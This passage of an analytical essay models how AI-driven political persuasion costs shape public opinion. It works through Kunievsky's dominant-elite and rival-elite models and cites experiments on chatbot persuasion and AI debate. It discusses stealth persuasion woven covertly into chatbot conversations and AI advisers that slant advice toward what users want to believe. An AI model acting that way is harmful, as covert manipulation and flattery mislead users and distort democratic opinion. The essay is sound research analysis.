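However, each further gain in the model's own persuasiveness can take much more computation than the last. If the trend in the *Levers* study holds, adding 4.8 points of persuasion through model size alone would take a thousand times as much training computation.

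### Tipping points and learning

Sometimes each person is easier to persuade than the one before. Imagine a town of 100 people where 20 support a policy. One of the others will join once 25 people support it, another once 26 do, another once 27 do, and so on. A persuader only has to win over five people, and then everyone else follows.

If k is $1 million and winning is worth $20 million, D is about 4.5 points and the persuader spends nothing. If k falls by a quarter, five points cost $18.75 million and the persuader wins the whole town. This modest fall in price shifts opinion by 80 points instead of leaving it unchanged, so the square-root rule no longer limits how far opinion moves.

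Moving gradually can also fail. At 84.4% retention, the shift from weekly pushes of 0.7 points levels off at 4.5 points, short of the tipping point, while pushes of 0.8 points reach it after about 22 weeks. Once the town has tipped, supporters keep one another persuaded, and the persuader no longer has to keep pushing to hold opinion in place.

Something similar could happen without any social influence. If a persuader broadcast the same arguments to the whole split town, no opponent would change their vote until the arguments had moved them more than three points, and then all 55 would switch together.

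Marketing research offers a rough parallel. *The Shape of Advertising Response Functions Revisited* (Vakratsas, Feinberg and Bass, 2004) models brands' market shares with one regime in which advertising has no effect and another in which it has diminishing returns. If a small budget leaves a campaign in the first regime, the early spending achieves nothing, and only after the campaign reaches the second does each further gain cost more than the last. The model concerns consumer brands, and political opinion may behave differently.

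Experience can also reduce the effort that persuasion takes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simulated campaign that spreads 4,000 units of effort over 543 constituencies, putting each unit where it adds most to the expected number of seats won. At first, the most-contacted tenth of seats receives 30% of the effort. When the campaign learns from past contact, that share reaches 66% by the fifth cycle, and the number of seats it contacts falls from 343 to 206. What the campaign learns about a seat makes further effort there more effective, so it keeps returning to the same seats.

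The parameters are illustrative and the campaign has no rival, so the size of the effect means little. But the mechanism is plausible for an AI system that learns from every conversation. Because large shifts of opinion take disproportionately more effort, a persuader would normally spread its effort across many places. If it learns as it goes, it could instead concentrate on a few and leave opinion elsewhere untouched.

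### Costs that differ by issue, direction and starting point

Kunievsky's cost of persuasion depends only on the size of the shift, but actual costs also vary with the issue. Sides and colleagues estimate that winning a vote for president costs almost three times as much as winning one for governor, probably because voters know less about the candidates for governor. If k differed by the same ratio, D would be about 1.7 times as large in the governor's race. Opportunities for stealth persuasion vary even more by topic. On the platform built by Velez and colleagues, 1.8% of conversations were about economic problems, compared with 0.3% about immigration and 0.04% about abortion.

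The direction of persuasion also matters. In the stealth experiment, the chatbot could work in arguments for UBI more naturally than arguments against it. People in the pro-UBI group had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned the policy, compared with 1.8 in the anti-UBI group. Yet a single overt conversation moved supporters of UBI almost twice as far as opponents. The arguments that are easier to work into a conversation may therefore not be the more persuasive ones.

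The formulas still hold if each direction has its own k. In the benchmark by Chen, Kalla and Le, one model moved opponents of liberal policies about 2.2 times as far as supporters. If the cost grows with the square of the number of people contacted, D is proportional to the effect of each conversation, so a persuader on the liberal side could shift opinion 2.2 times as far for the same money.

The initial level of support may matter most for the distribution of opinion. In Kunievsky's model, raising support from 45% to 50% costs the same as raising it from 90% to 95%, even though the first shift requires winning over one in eleven opponents and the second requires winning over half. The remaining opponents of a very popular policy may also hold firmer views. Velez and colleagues found some sign that an overt conversation moved people with stronger views less, although this depended on how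 the researchers analyzed the data.

If views follow a bell curve, the same small shift in views also changes about twice as many votes when the public is evenly split as when support is at 10%. Opinion would therefore cost least to move where the public is already divided, and building or breaking a large majority would be harder than it would be if cost depended only on how far opinion moves. D, the savings from gradual change and the cost of holding opinion in place would all depend on the starting level of support.

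Persuading people of something true may also be cheaper, since more facts support it and rivals have less to correct. The *Levers* study shows little sign of this advantage, because the most persuasive combinations of models and prompts tended to make less accurate claims. But those conversations were about political positions, which are mostly neither true nor false. If truth does lower the cost, a persuader whose claim is true has a smaller k and a larger D, and someone spreading a falsehood may have to spend more to keep people believing it.

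## What one dominant persuader would do to public opinion

Larger shifts in opinion are increasingly hard to produce, which limits how far a persuader can move the public but doesn't determine which way it would want to move them. Kunievsky's *Polarization by Design* concludes that a persuader with no rival, who may want a different policy in future, does better to keep the public close to an even split than to build the largest possible majority for its current policy.

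Kunievsky calls a dominant persuader an elite, an actor that can choose policy and spend resources to move public opinion. It might be a ruling party with influence over the chatbots most people use. The elite still needs majority support for any policy it chooses.

### A ruler who may want the opposite next year

Suppose a country chooses every year between free trade and tariffs, and a share p of the public supports free trade. The majority view becomes policy, and if the public is split exactly in half, the elite decides. Because world markets change, the elite wants free trade with probability π each year and tariffs otherwise, regardless of what it wanted the year before. It earns H in each year that it gets the policy it wants and nothing in other years. Before each decision, it can move public support to any level, at a convex cost c(x) for a shift of x.

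Kunievsky first solves the model for two years, working backwards. In the last year the elite has no future to think about, so it pays only for a shift that wins the decision in front of it. As before, D is the largest shift worth buying for one decision. This divides the possible levels of support into four regions:

| Support for free trade (p) | If the elite wants free trade | If the elite wants tariffs | Expected payoff |
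|---|---|---|---|
| More than D below half | Gives up | Already has its policy | (1 − π)H |
| Less than D below half | Raises support to half | Already has its policy | H − πc(½ − p) |
| Less than D above half | Already has its policy | Lowers support to half | H − (1 − π)c(p − ½) |
| More than D above half | Already has its policy | Gives up | πH |

The elite's expected payoff is highest when opinion is evenly split, because it then gets H at no cost, whichever policy it turns out to want. The payoff falls as opinion moves away from an even split in either direction, because a reversal becomes more expensive. It levels off once a reversal would cost more than it is worth.

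In the first year, the elite may therefore spend money to win that year's decision, to make the next year's cheaper to win, or both. Neither goal is a reason to move opinion further from an even split. If the elite wants tariffs and 30% of the public supports free trade, pushing that down to 20% costs money, doesn't change this year's decision and makes a later switch to free trade more expensive. Going past an even split is also wasteful, because at exactly half the elite can already choose either policy.

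The elite has three sensible options: leave opinion alone, move it part of the way to an even split, or move it all the way. If support is so lopsided that the elite would not pay to reverse it next year, a small move is useless, so the elite should either make a large move or leave opinion alone.

### Weakening a majority that already agrees

The strangest case is the one where the elite already has its policy and still pays to shrink the majority behind it. With the quadratic cost kx², the elite chooses first-year support p₁, starting from p₀ below half, to make this total as small as possible:

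k(p₁ − p₀)² + βπ × k(½ − p₁)²

The first term is what it pays now. The second is the cost of a reversal next year, multiplied by the chance of needing one and by a discount factor β, which makes future money count for less. The solution is

½ − p₁ = (½ − p₀) / (1 + βπ)

This example applies Kunievsky's model with H = 1, β = 0.9 and π = 0.5, and its numbers do not appear in the paper. βπ is 0.45, so the elite divides the gap between support and 50% by 1.45. If support starts at 30%, which is 20 points below half, the elite moves it to about 36%, which is 14 points below.

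With k = 10 and x measured as a share of the public, D is about 32 points. If the elite leaves support at 30%, the expected cost of a reversal next year is 0.18. Moving support to 36% costs 0.04 now but lowers next year's expected cost to 0.09, which reduces the total by almost a third. Moving it to 50% now would cost 0.40. The partial move works like insurance. Because costs are convex, two smaller shifts cost less than one large one, and the elite makes the second only if it changes its mind.

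If an elite wants free trade but only 30% of the public does, the elite raises support to 50% at once. This wins the decision and also leaves opinion in the best place for it the following year.

In both situations, the elite intervenes only if support is within D√(1 + βπ) of an even split, or about 1.2 times D in this example. The range is wider than D because moving opinion this year also leaves the elite better placed next year. At k = 10, an elite that wants free trade will raise support from 15% to 50% at a cost of 1.23, although this year's decision is worth only 1, but it will not raise support to 50% if it starts at 10%.

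The table shows where support ends up after the first year if the elite already has its policy.

| Support before | k = 40 | k = 10 | k = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 20% | 29% | 29% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% | 36% |
| 40% | 43% | 43% | 43% |

All three costs are low. In the last section's running example, winning was worth $25 million and spending that much shifted support by five points, which corresponds to k = 400. At that cost, the elite would intervene only if support was between 44% and 56%.

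AI might also improve forecasting, which can raise or lower polarization. Suppose the elite wants tariffs now and support for free trade is 30%. If there is only a 10% chance that the elite will want free trade next year, it has little reason to prepare for that change and moves support to just 32%. If the chance is 90%, it moves support to 39%. Kunievsky therefore expects polarization to jump when a ruler is temporarily in an unusual situation and can see that it will soon end.

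### When the decisions never stop

Kunievsky then proves that the direction is the same when the decisions continue forever. Wherever support starts, the elite either leaves it unchanged or moves it toward an even split, but never past it. Once support reaches exactly half, it stays there.

The proof is about the shape of the value function, which gives the elite's expected payoff from now on for each level of support. It starts with any guess at this function that rises until support reaches half and falls afterwards. Under that guess, the elite has no reason to move support away from half or past it, for the same reasons as in the two-year case.

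Next, suppose public support is 30% instead of 20%. The elite could make the same shift it would have made from 20%, stopping if it reached half. It would spend no more on persuasion, end at least as close to an even split, and do at least as well in the current decision. Starting at 30% is therefore worth at least as much to the elite as starting at 20%, and the recalculated function still peaks in the middle. Because the elite discounts the future, each recalculation reduces the remaining error to at most β times its previous size. The guesses therefore converge on the true value function, which has the same shape.

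This establishes which way the elite would move opinion, but doesn't guarantee that opinion gets there. The elite can also leave opinion alone, and in Kunievsky's numerical solutions an elite facing high costs does so for most publics. It intervenes more widely when it is more patient or the stakes are higher.

A long future matters a great deal in the worked example. If the elite jumps to an even split whenever the public opposes what it wants, then in other years it divides the distance by 1 + z, where z is the positive solution of

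z² + (1 − β)z − βπ = 0

Kunievsky doesn't derive this formula. It follows from the quadratic cost and holds for any public within D√(1 + z) of an even split. With the same numbers as before, z is about 0.62, so the range is 1.27 times D. The elite now moves 30% support to 38% instead of 36%. At k = 10, the public with 10% support, which the two-year elite ignored, is just inside the range. The elite moves support there to 25% if its policy is already in place and to 50% if it is not.

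Since the elite has a 50% chance of wanting the other policy each year, it takes two years on average for opinion to split exactly evenly. After that, the elite gets every decision it wants and never spends anything on persuasion again. Such a persuader would be hard to detect from its spending, because all of that spending would happen early.

### Whether cheaper persuasion speeds up polarization

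Kunievsky concludes that as AI makes persuasion cheaper, a dominant elite will drive the public toward an even split faster. The formal result is that the elite moves public opinion at least as far under the cheaper of two cost functions. But the proof assumes that the value of the future is the same under both. That value depends on the cost of later persuasion, which would also fall if the technology improved permanently.

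The proof covers a temporary fall in k, the cost of persuasion. If k is halved this year and returns to normal next year, the elite in the two-year example moves support from 30% to 39% this year, instead of 36%, because it does more of its persuading while k is low. If it expects k to halve next year, it moves support only to 34% this year. A ruler who expects much better AI therefore has a reason to wait.

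If the price halves in both years, the two effects cancel and the elite still moves support to 36%. The formula for the partial move does not contain k. The same result holds for any cost function, quadratic or not, if all costs fall in the same proportion, because the elite is only choosing how to divide the cost between this year and next.

Lower persuasion costs do lead the elite to move publics that are more lopsided. In the table, the elite leaves the 30% public alone at k = 40 but moves it at k = 10, and it moves the 10% public only when k falls to 2.5. So a weaker form of Kunievsky's conclusion holds, although lower costs don't make the elite act any faster on publics it was already moving.

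The benefit of moving opinion also shrinks as persuasion gets cheaper. For a public at 30%, moving it part of the way instead of doing nothing is worth 14% of H at k = 25, 5.6% at k = 10 and 1.4% at k = 2.5. Above k = 36, moving this public isn't worth the cost, so the elite does nothing. The incentive to polarize is therefore strongest when persuasion is expensive but still affordable. If persuasion were free, the elite could reverse any majority whenever it liked, so an even split would have no insurance value.

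The benefit is small, so other goals could easily outweigh it. In Kunievsky's model, the elite gets the same payoff from 51% support as from 95%, but real rulers often want more than a bare win. Simpser, in *Why Governments and Parties Manipulate Elections*, documents governments that cheat in elections they could not have lost, and argues that a large margin makes them look strong to citizens, bureaucrats and rivals. The book is about election fraud, but a ruler could value a large majority in opinion polls for the same reason.

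Suppose the elite gains an extra 0.5% of H for each percentage point by which the majority for its preferred policy exceeds half. In the two-year example with k = 10, the elite still weakens its majority, but only raises opposition from 30% to 34%. With k = 2.5, it lowers opposition to 26%, moving opinion away from an even split. When k is below about 4, insurance saves so little and extra support costs so little that the elite prefers to build its majority. Very cheap persuasion could therefore reduce this measure of polarization if rulers value big majorities even slightly.

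The argument also holds only if costs are strongly convex, meaning that each extra point costs much more than the last. If every point costs the same, the elite saves nothing by paying in advance and does better to wait and see whether it needs a reversal. The last section compared cost functions that all put the cost of a five-point shift at $25 million. When support is at 46% and the elite is already getting its way, the elite moves opinion by 1.2 points if the cost is purely quadratic, by 0.3 points if half the cost of a five-point shift is proportional to its size, and not at all if the whole cost is proportional. In the television evidence, votes rose almost in proportion to a candidate's lead in ads, which suggests that the insurance motive is weak for small shifts.

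### Closely divided and deeply divided

The elite in this model wants a public that is easy to tip. Whether such a public is polarized in the ordinary sense depends on how far apart people are, which the two-policy variance p(1 − p) doesn't measure. In the united town, everyone answers 5 and nobody supports the policy. If an elite moved half the town to 6, opinion would be evenly split and p(1 − p) would rise from zero to its maximum, but no two people would be more than one point apart. In the scattered town, where 50 of the 110 people are in favor, the elite could create an even split by moving five people from 5 to 6, and the standard deviation of answers would rise only from 3.16 to 3.17.

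The political scientist Morris Fiorina has long argued that the United States is closely but not deeply divided. In *Once More Unto the Breach*, Fiorina (2024) contrasts two distributions of opinion that can both produce tied elections. One is a bell curve, with most people near the center, and the other has one peak on the left and another on the right. In five decades of survey data, Fiorina finds more moderates than liberals or conservatives, with little change over time. On five issues that surveys have tracked since 1984, extreme answers have become somewhat more common, but most people still choose an answer in between.

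Polling on abortion shows how much the choice of measure matters. In a 2024 Pew survey that Fiorina cites, 63% of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 36% said it should be illegal in all or most. When the answers are reduced to these two sides, their variance is 93% of the maximum possible. But 66% of respondents chose one of the two "most cases" answers, and only a third wanted abortion always legal or always illegal.

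Abramowitz and Saunders (2008) reject Fiorina's picture in *Is Polarization a Myth?* They found that ideological polarization among ordinary Americans had risen dramatically since the 1970s, and that the divisions were deepest among the most interested and informed. Fiorina replies that measures combining many issues show each person's views becoming more consistent across issues, but not more extreme. The two sides disagree more about whether holding consistent views counts as polarization than about the data.

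Kunievsky's argument needs only that both kinds of even split are possible, and the model doesn't show which one an elite would produce. An elite may favor a split that leaves many people near the line. The easiest way to reach half is usually to persuade people who are already near it, since most of them need to move only a little. The elite would also want them to stay there so that it could easily win them back. Two distant, hostile camps would be of little use to an elite that wanted to keep its options open, because few people in either could be persuaded to switch.

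Experiments also suggest that policy views and hostility respond differently to AI. Walter (2025, *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*) found in two randomized experiments with representative American samples that chatbots reduced disagreement on issues but barely changed most measures of hostility. Argyle and colleagues similarly found that persuasive messages could moderate people's views but had weaker and less consistent effects on their willingness to respect opponents' democratic rights. These experiments brought views closer together, so we can't tell from them whether pushing a public toward an even split would also leave hostility unchanged.

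Partisan hostility is hard to measure. In *What About Affective Polarization?* (2024), Fiorina describes a survey by Eitan Hersh in the northeastern United States. About a third of Democrats and a fifth of Republicans said they would be upset if their child married someone from the other party. Among baseball fans, about a fifth said the same about a fan of the rival team. Hersh concluded that many people who give such answers are playing a role and do not hate the other side.

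An even split could still increase hostility indirectly. When every decision is close, each side has more to gain from campaigning and more to fear from losing. Kunievsky leaves out these effects and the risk of political violence, but notes that even a well-meaning elite could cause harm by ignoring them.

### Opinion that drifts back

In the model, opinion stays wherever the elite puts it until the elite moves it again. In the experiments it drifts back, which weakens the case for paying in advance. Suppose support for free trade is naturally 30% and a share r of any shift survives until the next decision. The best partial move from 30%, again for an elite that already has its policy in the two-year example, is then

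βπr(½ − p₀) / (1 + βπr²)

Kunievsky's paper does not include this extension. If the shift in opinion does not fade, the formula gives 6.2 points, as before. If decisions come a week apart and 84.4% of the shift remains, as in the social media side test, it gives 5.8 points. If they come ten months apart and 14% remains, as in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, it gives 1.2 points, with less than 0.2 points left by the next decision. The saving from paying in advance drops from 31% of the expected cost to under 1%.

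Major policy decisions are usually months or years apart, so this fast decay may be the most damaging objection to the insurance argument. An elite would do better to save its money and campaign shortly before each decision. Opinion would swing toward whatever the elite wanted at the time and then return to its natural level, which might be far from an even split. If part of each shift is permanent, however, the elite can build on that part, and some of Kunievsky's pull toward the middle remains.

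No one can place opinion at exactly 50%, either. If the elite's control has a standard error of two points, aiming for an even split will produce the wrong majority half the time. To be 95% sure of winning, the elite has to aim about 3.3 points past 50%, so each reversal means moving opinion by 6.6 points. That would cost 0.04 at k = 10, which the elite would accept, but 1.7 at k = 400, which is more than the decision is worth.

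### People who resist, and people who follow

The public in this model never notices the manipulation, but real people become harder to persuade when they suspect an agenda. If warnings halved the effect of every conversation, the elite would need twice as many conversations for the same shift, and with a quadratic cost, k would rise from 10 to 40. According to the earlier table, the elite would then not try to shift the publics at 20% and 30%. Persuading people before any decision depends on it might also use up trust that the elite will need later.

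*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* models resistance to an AI that knows more than its user and has an incentive to slant its advice toward what the user would like to believe. People who understand this incentive discount the predictable part of the slant, but they still learn less than they would from a neutral adviser because the AI's messages depend less on the facts. People who underestimate the incentive mistake the slant for information, and their beliefs polarize. If a dominant elite slanted the advice instead, some people would presumably see through it, so opinion would shift mostly among those who did not.

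A politician can outmaneuver even perfectly rational voters. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies a politician who cannot lie but can choose which questions an official investigation will answer. In its example, a reform would leave one of three voters better off by 1.1 and each of the other two worse off by 1. Nobody knows which voter would gain, so each expects to lose 0.3 on average and votes no.

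The politician then orders a study that truthfully identifies one of the losers. Each of the other two voters now has an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, an average gain of 0.05, so both vote yes. The reform passes every time, and the three voters together lose 0.9. Support rises from none to two-thirds without anyone believing anything false. A persuader who can decide what each person learns may therefore be able to win a majority without falsehoods or gullible listeners.

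Some people go further and adopt whatever position their leaders take. In *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, Slothuus and Bisgaard surveyed Danish citizens five times around two occasions when a party suddenly reversed its position on a major welfare issue. Voters followed their party, according to Aarhus BSS's summary, *When parties change their position, voters follow*. If a ruler's supporters will change their minds on request, the ruler can easily reverse public opinion even when 80% support a policy, and so doesn't need to keep the public close to evenly split. This applies only to voters who trust the ruler's party, but a dominant party may have enough of them.

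### Rules that require more than a majority

The elite aims for an even split because policy changes at 50% support. Kunievsky suggests that consensus requirements, like majority rule, give rulers a reason to polarize the public, but a stricter rule changes the level of support the elite aims for. Suppose the country has tariffs unless 60% of the public supports free trade. The proof works the same way with 60% in place of half. An elite that started with an evenly split public would now move it toward 60%, and the variance would fall from 0.25 to 0.24. If free trade needed 90% support, the elite would aim for 90%, where the variance is 0.09. A strong consensus requirement would therefore lead a dominant elite to build agreement, but only as much as the rule required.

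The result is different if the rule protects whichever policy is in force. Suppose any change needs 60% support. The elite then needs 60% support for free trade to adopt it, and must bring that support down to 40% to restore tariffs, so every full reversal requires moving opinion by 20 points. If the elite does this all at once, the cost at k = 10 is 40% of what the decision is worth, so the reversal is still worthwhile. At k = 400 the cost would be 16 times what the decision is worth, and the elite would have to keep the existing policy or spread the shift over several years.

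Stricter voting rules can also change what voters learn. In the three-voter example, a unanimity rule would block the reform, because the voter the study identified as the loser would vote against it. Alonso and Câmara show that a politician who needs more votes may have to provide more informative evidence. When voters agree on which circumstances make a proposal better or worse, and a majority would reject it without new evidence, a majority prefers any supermajority rule to simple majority. If all voters would also make the same choice once they knew the facts, every voter prefers unanimity.

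## What rival persuaders would do to public opinion

A ruler with no rival benefits from an evenly split public because its opinion is easy to shift. This becomes a risk when a rival is about to take power, because the rival can shift it just as easily. Kunievsky adds a second elite to the model and finds that competition can lead rulers to build large majorities.

### Two elites that take turns

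Suppose the country still chooses every year between free trade and tariffs. Elite A rules this year and elite B next year. Persuasion costs both the same, and only the elite in power can move opinion. Each earns H in a year when it gets the policy it wants. They always want opposite policies, but changing conditions can make them swap sides.

B moves last, so it acts as a dominant elite would in its final year. If the majority opposes what B wants, B moves opinion to an even split, as long as that takes a shift of no more than D, the largest shift worth making. If A leaves support within D of half, B will get its way next year whatever it turns out to want. A majority at least D beyond half is too large to be worth overturning. Kunievsky calls the smallest such majority a semi-lock. A semi-lock protects a policy rather than A, because the same majority helps B if the two elites swap sides.

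Kunievsky proves that A need consider only four moves: leave opinion alone, move it to an even split, build a semi-lock for one policy, or build one for the other. Suppose A wants free trade, 70% of the public agrees, and A is equally likely to want either policy next year. With H = 1, k = 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, D is about 32 points and the four moves compare as follows.

| A's move | Support for free trade afterwards | Payoff this year, minus cost | Expected payoff next year, discounted | Total |
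|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave opinion alone | 70% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Even split | 50% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Semi-lock for free trade | 82% | 0.86 | 0.45 | 1.31 |
| Semi-lock for tariffs | 18% | −2.66 | 0.45 | −2.21 |

A does best by raising support to 82%, which lowers the two-policy variance from 0.21 to 0.15. A dominant elite in the same position would lower support to 64%.

A would build this semi-lock from any starting point between about 60% and 82%. If support is between 50% and 60%, the semi-lock isn't worth building, so A takes this year's decision and lets B have the next. Between about 25% and 50%, A raises support to an even split, again winning only this year. Below 25%, A gives up on free trade for the year. At 20%, A even benefits from pushing support down to 18%, because that protects tariffs in case A wants them next year. So the same rivalry can move the public toward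 an even split or away from one, depending on where opinion starts.

### Why cheap persuasion ends the semi-lock

A semi-lock requires a larger majority when persuasion costs less, because the rival can then overturn a larger one. With the quadratic cost kx², the majority A needs is ½ + √(H/k). The table shows this majority for different costs, and what A does if 70% of the public already supports its policy.

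| k (with H = 1) | Majority needed | Two-policy variance at the semi-lock | A's best move from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 55% | 0.248 | Stay, already protected |
| 40 | 66% | 0.225 | Stay, already protected |
| 10 | 82% | 0.150 | Raise support to 82% |
| 5 | 95% | 0.050 | Raise support to 95% |
| 4 | 100% | 0 | Raise support to 100% |
| 2.5 | None is large enough | – | Stay, unprotected |

When k falls below 4H, moving half the public becomes worthwhile for B, so B can overturn even unanimous support. As the cost of persuasion falls, this measure of polarization therefore drops to zero and then jumps back up. At k = 2.5, A leaves support at 70%, and if B wants tariffs, it lowers support to 50%. Raising the stakes, H, has the same effect as lowering k, because only the ratio of H to k matters.

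Kunievsky also simulates two elites that alternate in power over 600 periods. When persuasion is expensive, they leave opinion alone across large ranges of support, including lopsided ones. When it is cheap, opinion converges on an even split, because neither elite can deter the other and each does best to take the decision while it is in power. At k = 10, elites tend to enlarge a majority that agrees with them and move an opposing one toward an even split. These are numerical results for particular settings, and there is no general proof like the one for a dominant elite. In a longer game, overturning a majority can improve B's position for later years, so B might pay more than H for it, and semi-locks could disappear at a higher k than the two-year formula implies.

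### Uncertain elections and fading majorities

A knows for certain that B will rule next year, but real governments don't know whether they will lose the next election. Suppose A might stay in power. A semi-lock would then hinder A itself if it changed its mind. In the example, A prefers the semi-lock only if its chance of staying in power is below about 42%. With a 50% chance, it does better to lower support from 70% to 66%, much as a dominant elite would.

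The semi-lock is more robust if the rivals have fixed goals, as many parties do. If A always wants free trade and B always wants tariffs, a majority that protects free trade is certain to help A next year. A would then build the 82% majority from any starting point above about 52%, and would still do so from 70% unless its chance of keeping power exceeded 85%. This fits Kunievsky's simulations, in which elites that can predict their future goals are more inclined to build consensus behind the policy they will probably keep wanting.

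Fading is a more serious problem. Suppose support for free trade is naturally 70% and A raises it to 82%. If 14% of that shift survives for ten months, as in the longest follow-up of AI persuasion, support is back below 72% when B takes over, and B can overturn it. Even if A persuaded everyone, support would fall below 82% in less than six weeks at the rate of decay in the social media side test by Velez and colleagues. A semi-lock can therefore last from one government to the next only if much of the shift is permanent or A can keep persuading from opposition.

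The model also has only two policies. If there were three, and the one with the most support won, a ruler whose policy had 40% support could win by keeping the other 60% split equally between the alternatives. The ruler might gain more from getting opponents to disagree with each other than from winning any of them over. That strategy isn't possible with two policies, because everyone who opposes free trade must support tariffs.

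### Rivals who persuade at the same time

Opposition parties also campaign between elections, and a standard contest model shows what changes when both sides campaign at once. Suppose the public is evenly split, each side secretly chooses how far to push opinion, and the side that pushes further wins H. Pushing opinion by x again costs kx², which each side pays whether it wins or loses.

Neither side can follow a predictable plan, because the other would push slightly further and win. In equilibrium, each side randomizes its push between zero and D and spends half of H on average, so together they spend as much as the decision is worth. The pushes cancel on average, but the net shift in a single contest has a standard deviation of D/3, or about 10.5 points at k = 10.

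If the cost of persuasion falls to a quarter, D and the typical swing in opinion both double. Total spending stays the same because the rivals use everything they save to push harder. Unlike a semi-lock, this competition leaves the public fairly close to an even split, with an expected variance of 0.239 at k = 10.

*Navigating the Lobbying Landscape* (Giachini, Ciambezi and colleagues, 2025) describes similar swings in a simulation of people who influence each other. Members of a network try to judge whether some harmful event will happen, and each leans toward an optimistic or a pessimistic forecast. In every round, one person sends a message to their followers, and lobbyists can pay to send messages too until their budgets run out. One well-funded lobbyist can win over most networks that are open to new information. When two equally funded lobbyists push opposite forecasts, opinion can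 swing back and forth for a long time.

If people in the network mostly trust messages that match what they already believe, opinion instead splits into camps, and the lobbyists have less influence than people's peers. When lobbyists have the most influence, they do best by saving their messages for the end, presumably because later messages can undo earlier ones. When peers have more influence, lobbyists do better by sending messages early.

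Under the model's updating rule, two equal campaigns can push people apart. Suppose one forecast puts the chance of harm at 10% and the other at 90%, and a person gives the optimistic forecast a weight of 90%. If this person hears one message from each side and weighs them without bias, the messages cancel and the weight returns to 90%. With the strongest confirmation bias the model allows, the person takes in most of the agreeable message and almost none of the other, and the weight ends at 97% or 98%, depending on which message came first. Someone who began at 10% would end at 2% or 3%, so hearing both sides would widen the gap between the two people.

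### Who hears which side

Most of the AI experiments are evidence against such a strong bias, because people usually change their views more when a chatbot argues against those views than when it argues for them. Vargiu and Nai point out that chatbots in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues also did more to win over a candidate's opponents than to strengthen existing support. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

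People's reactions may depend on how extreme their views are. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested chatbots that framed their arguments in terms of political values. Among its 336 participants, moderates seemed easier to convince, while people with more extreme views sometimes held to them more firmly when the chatbot disagreed. This pattern came from an exploratory reading of the transcripts, so it still needs to be tested.

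If opponents do move further than supporters, rival chatbots that each reach everyone should bring opinions closer together. In the split town, suppose a conversation moves people 1.5 points when the chatbot argues against their view and 0.4 points when it argues for it, roughly as in the *Levers* study by Hackenburg and colleagues. If everyone talks to both sides' chatbots and the effects add up, the camps move from 2 and 8 to 3.1 and 6.9, and the standard deviation (SD) falls from 3 to 1.9. If each side's chatbot talks only to its own supporters, the camps move to 1.6 and 8.4, and the SD rises to 3.4. The average stays at 5 in both cases.

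AI could narrow differences in opinion when parties use it to convert voters and widen them when parties use it to mobilize supporters. A party trying to change votes should talk to people who don't yet support it. A party that wants donations, volunteers or turnout has more reason to talk to its own side, which supplied most of the extra signatures in the British petition experiments.

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2025) expect targeted political ads to divide voters. In the theoretical model in their paper, *AI and Social Media*, competition between parties encourages platforms to make money from these ads instead of subscriptions. The ads polarize voters, and the parties respond by moving apart too. When one party is dominant, the platform earns more from subscriptions, so none of this happens.

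This is nearly the reverse of Kunievsky's result, in which a dominant elite divides the public and a rival can give that elite a reason to unite the public. The models disagree partly because Kunievsky's elites choose only how many people support each policy, while parties that can send different messages to different groups can push those groups apart without changing total support. Both effects could occur in one country, with parties building a broad majority on one issue while driving their core supporters further from everyone else.

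### Experiments with arguments from both sides

In ordinary politics, people often hear both sides. The closest experiments to this are studies of AI debate, which test whether people judge the truth better when two AI systems argue against each other. These studies mostly use factual questions with known answers, but they show how much an opposing argument reduces the first one's influence.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters that took opposite sides or one GPT-4o adviser that argued for a single side. The adviser's side was randomly assigned, so it was wrong about half the time.

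People switched answers in about 60% of sessions when the single adviser disagreed with their first answer, but in only 26% after a debate. About half of the people who were right at first ended up wrong after the single adviser argued for the opposite answer.

Debates moved people less than a single adviser did, but more often in the right direction. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after talking to one adviser. If those percentages held for every claim, the variance of the two-option answers would have fallen from 0.23 to 0.21 after a debate and hardly changed after a single adviser. Debate improved accuracy about equally for people with mainstream and skeptical views, so the small gap between them did not narrow.

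Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar advantage for debate with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar topics, such as supersonic aircraft. A total of 507 people took part. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas a single adviser didn't improve it (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The debate group started lower and had more room to improve, which may explain part of the difference.

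Average opinion in that debate group moved by 16 percentage points, but the variance stayed at 0.24 because the majority switched from one answer to the other. Two-sided persuasion can therefore change a society's majority view without reducing disagreement.

Policy questions usually have no correct answer, so rival arguments are less likely to lead people to the same view. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that was balanced, always disagreed with them or always agreed. Opinions changed for 31% of people with the balanced chatbot, 59% with the one that disagreed and 33% with the one that agreed. The study is small, but it suggests that adding a second side roughly halves the effect of an opposing argument.

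An AI that argues for the middle can narrow the spread of opinion considerably. Walter gave GPT-4o one set of arguments for people on the left and another for people on the right, and told it to move both toward the center of a seven-point scale. In an experiment with 811 Americans on support for Ukraine, this reduced polarization, measured as distance from the middle answer, by about 20 percentage points compared with a control chatbot. The effect was still detectable about a month later, when 70% of the participants answered the question again in what looked like an unrelated survey.

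That comparison probably overstates how much the persuasive chatbot moved people. Walter told the control chatbot to make participants feel validated and more confident in their views, so it may have kept some of them further from the center than they would otherwise have been. A second experiment, on immigration, compared AI with human persuaders who could earn a $1 bonus and with a written list of the same arguments. Polarization fell by roughly 10 percentage points from its starting level in all three groups. Some of this fall could have happened without persuasion, because the experiment left out people who began at the midpoint and everyone else had more room to move toward it than away.

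A chatbot without such a goal may do much less. *DeliberationBench* (2026) analyzed 4,088 policy discussions between people and language models and found no evidence that the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed. Rival campaigns would have even less reason to aim for the middle. If their chatbots do bring people together, it will be a side effect of each side trying to win over the other's voters.

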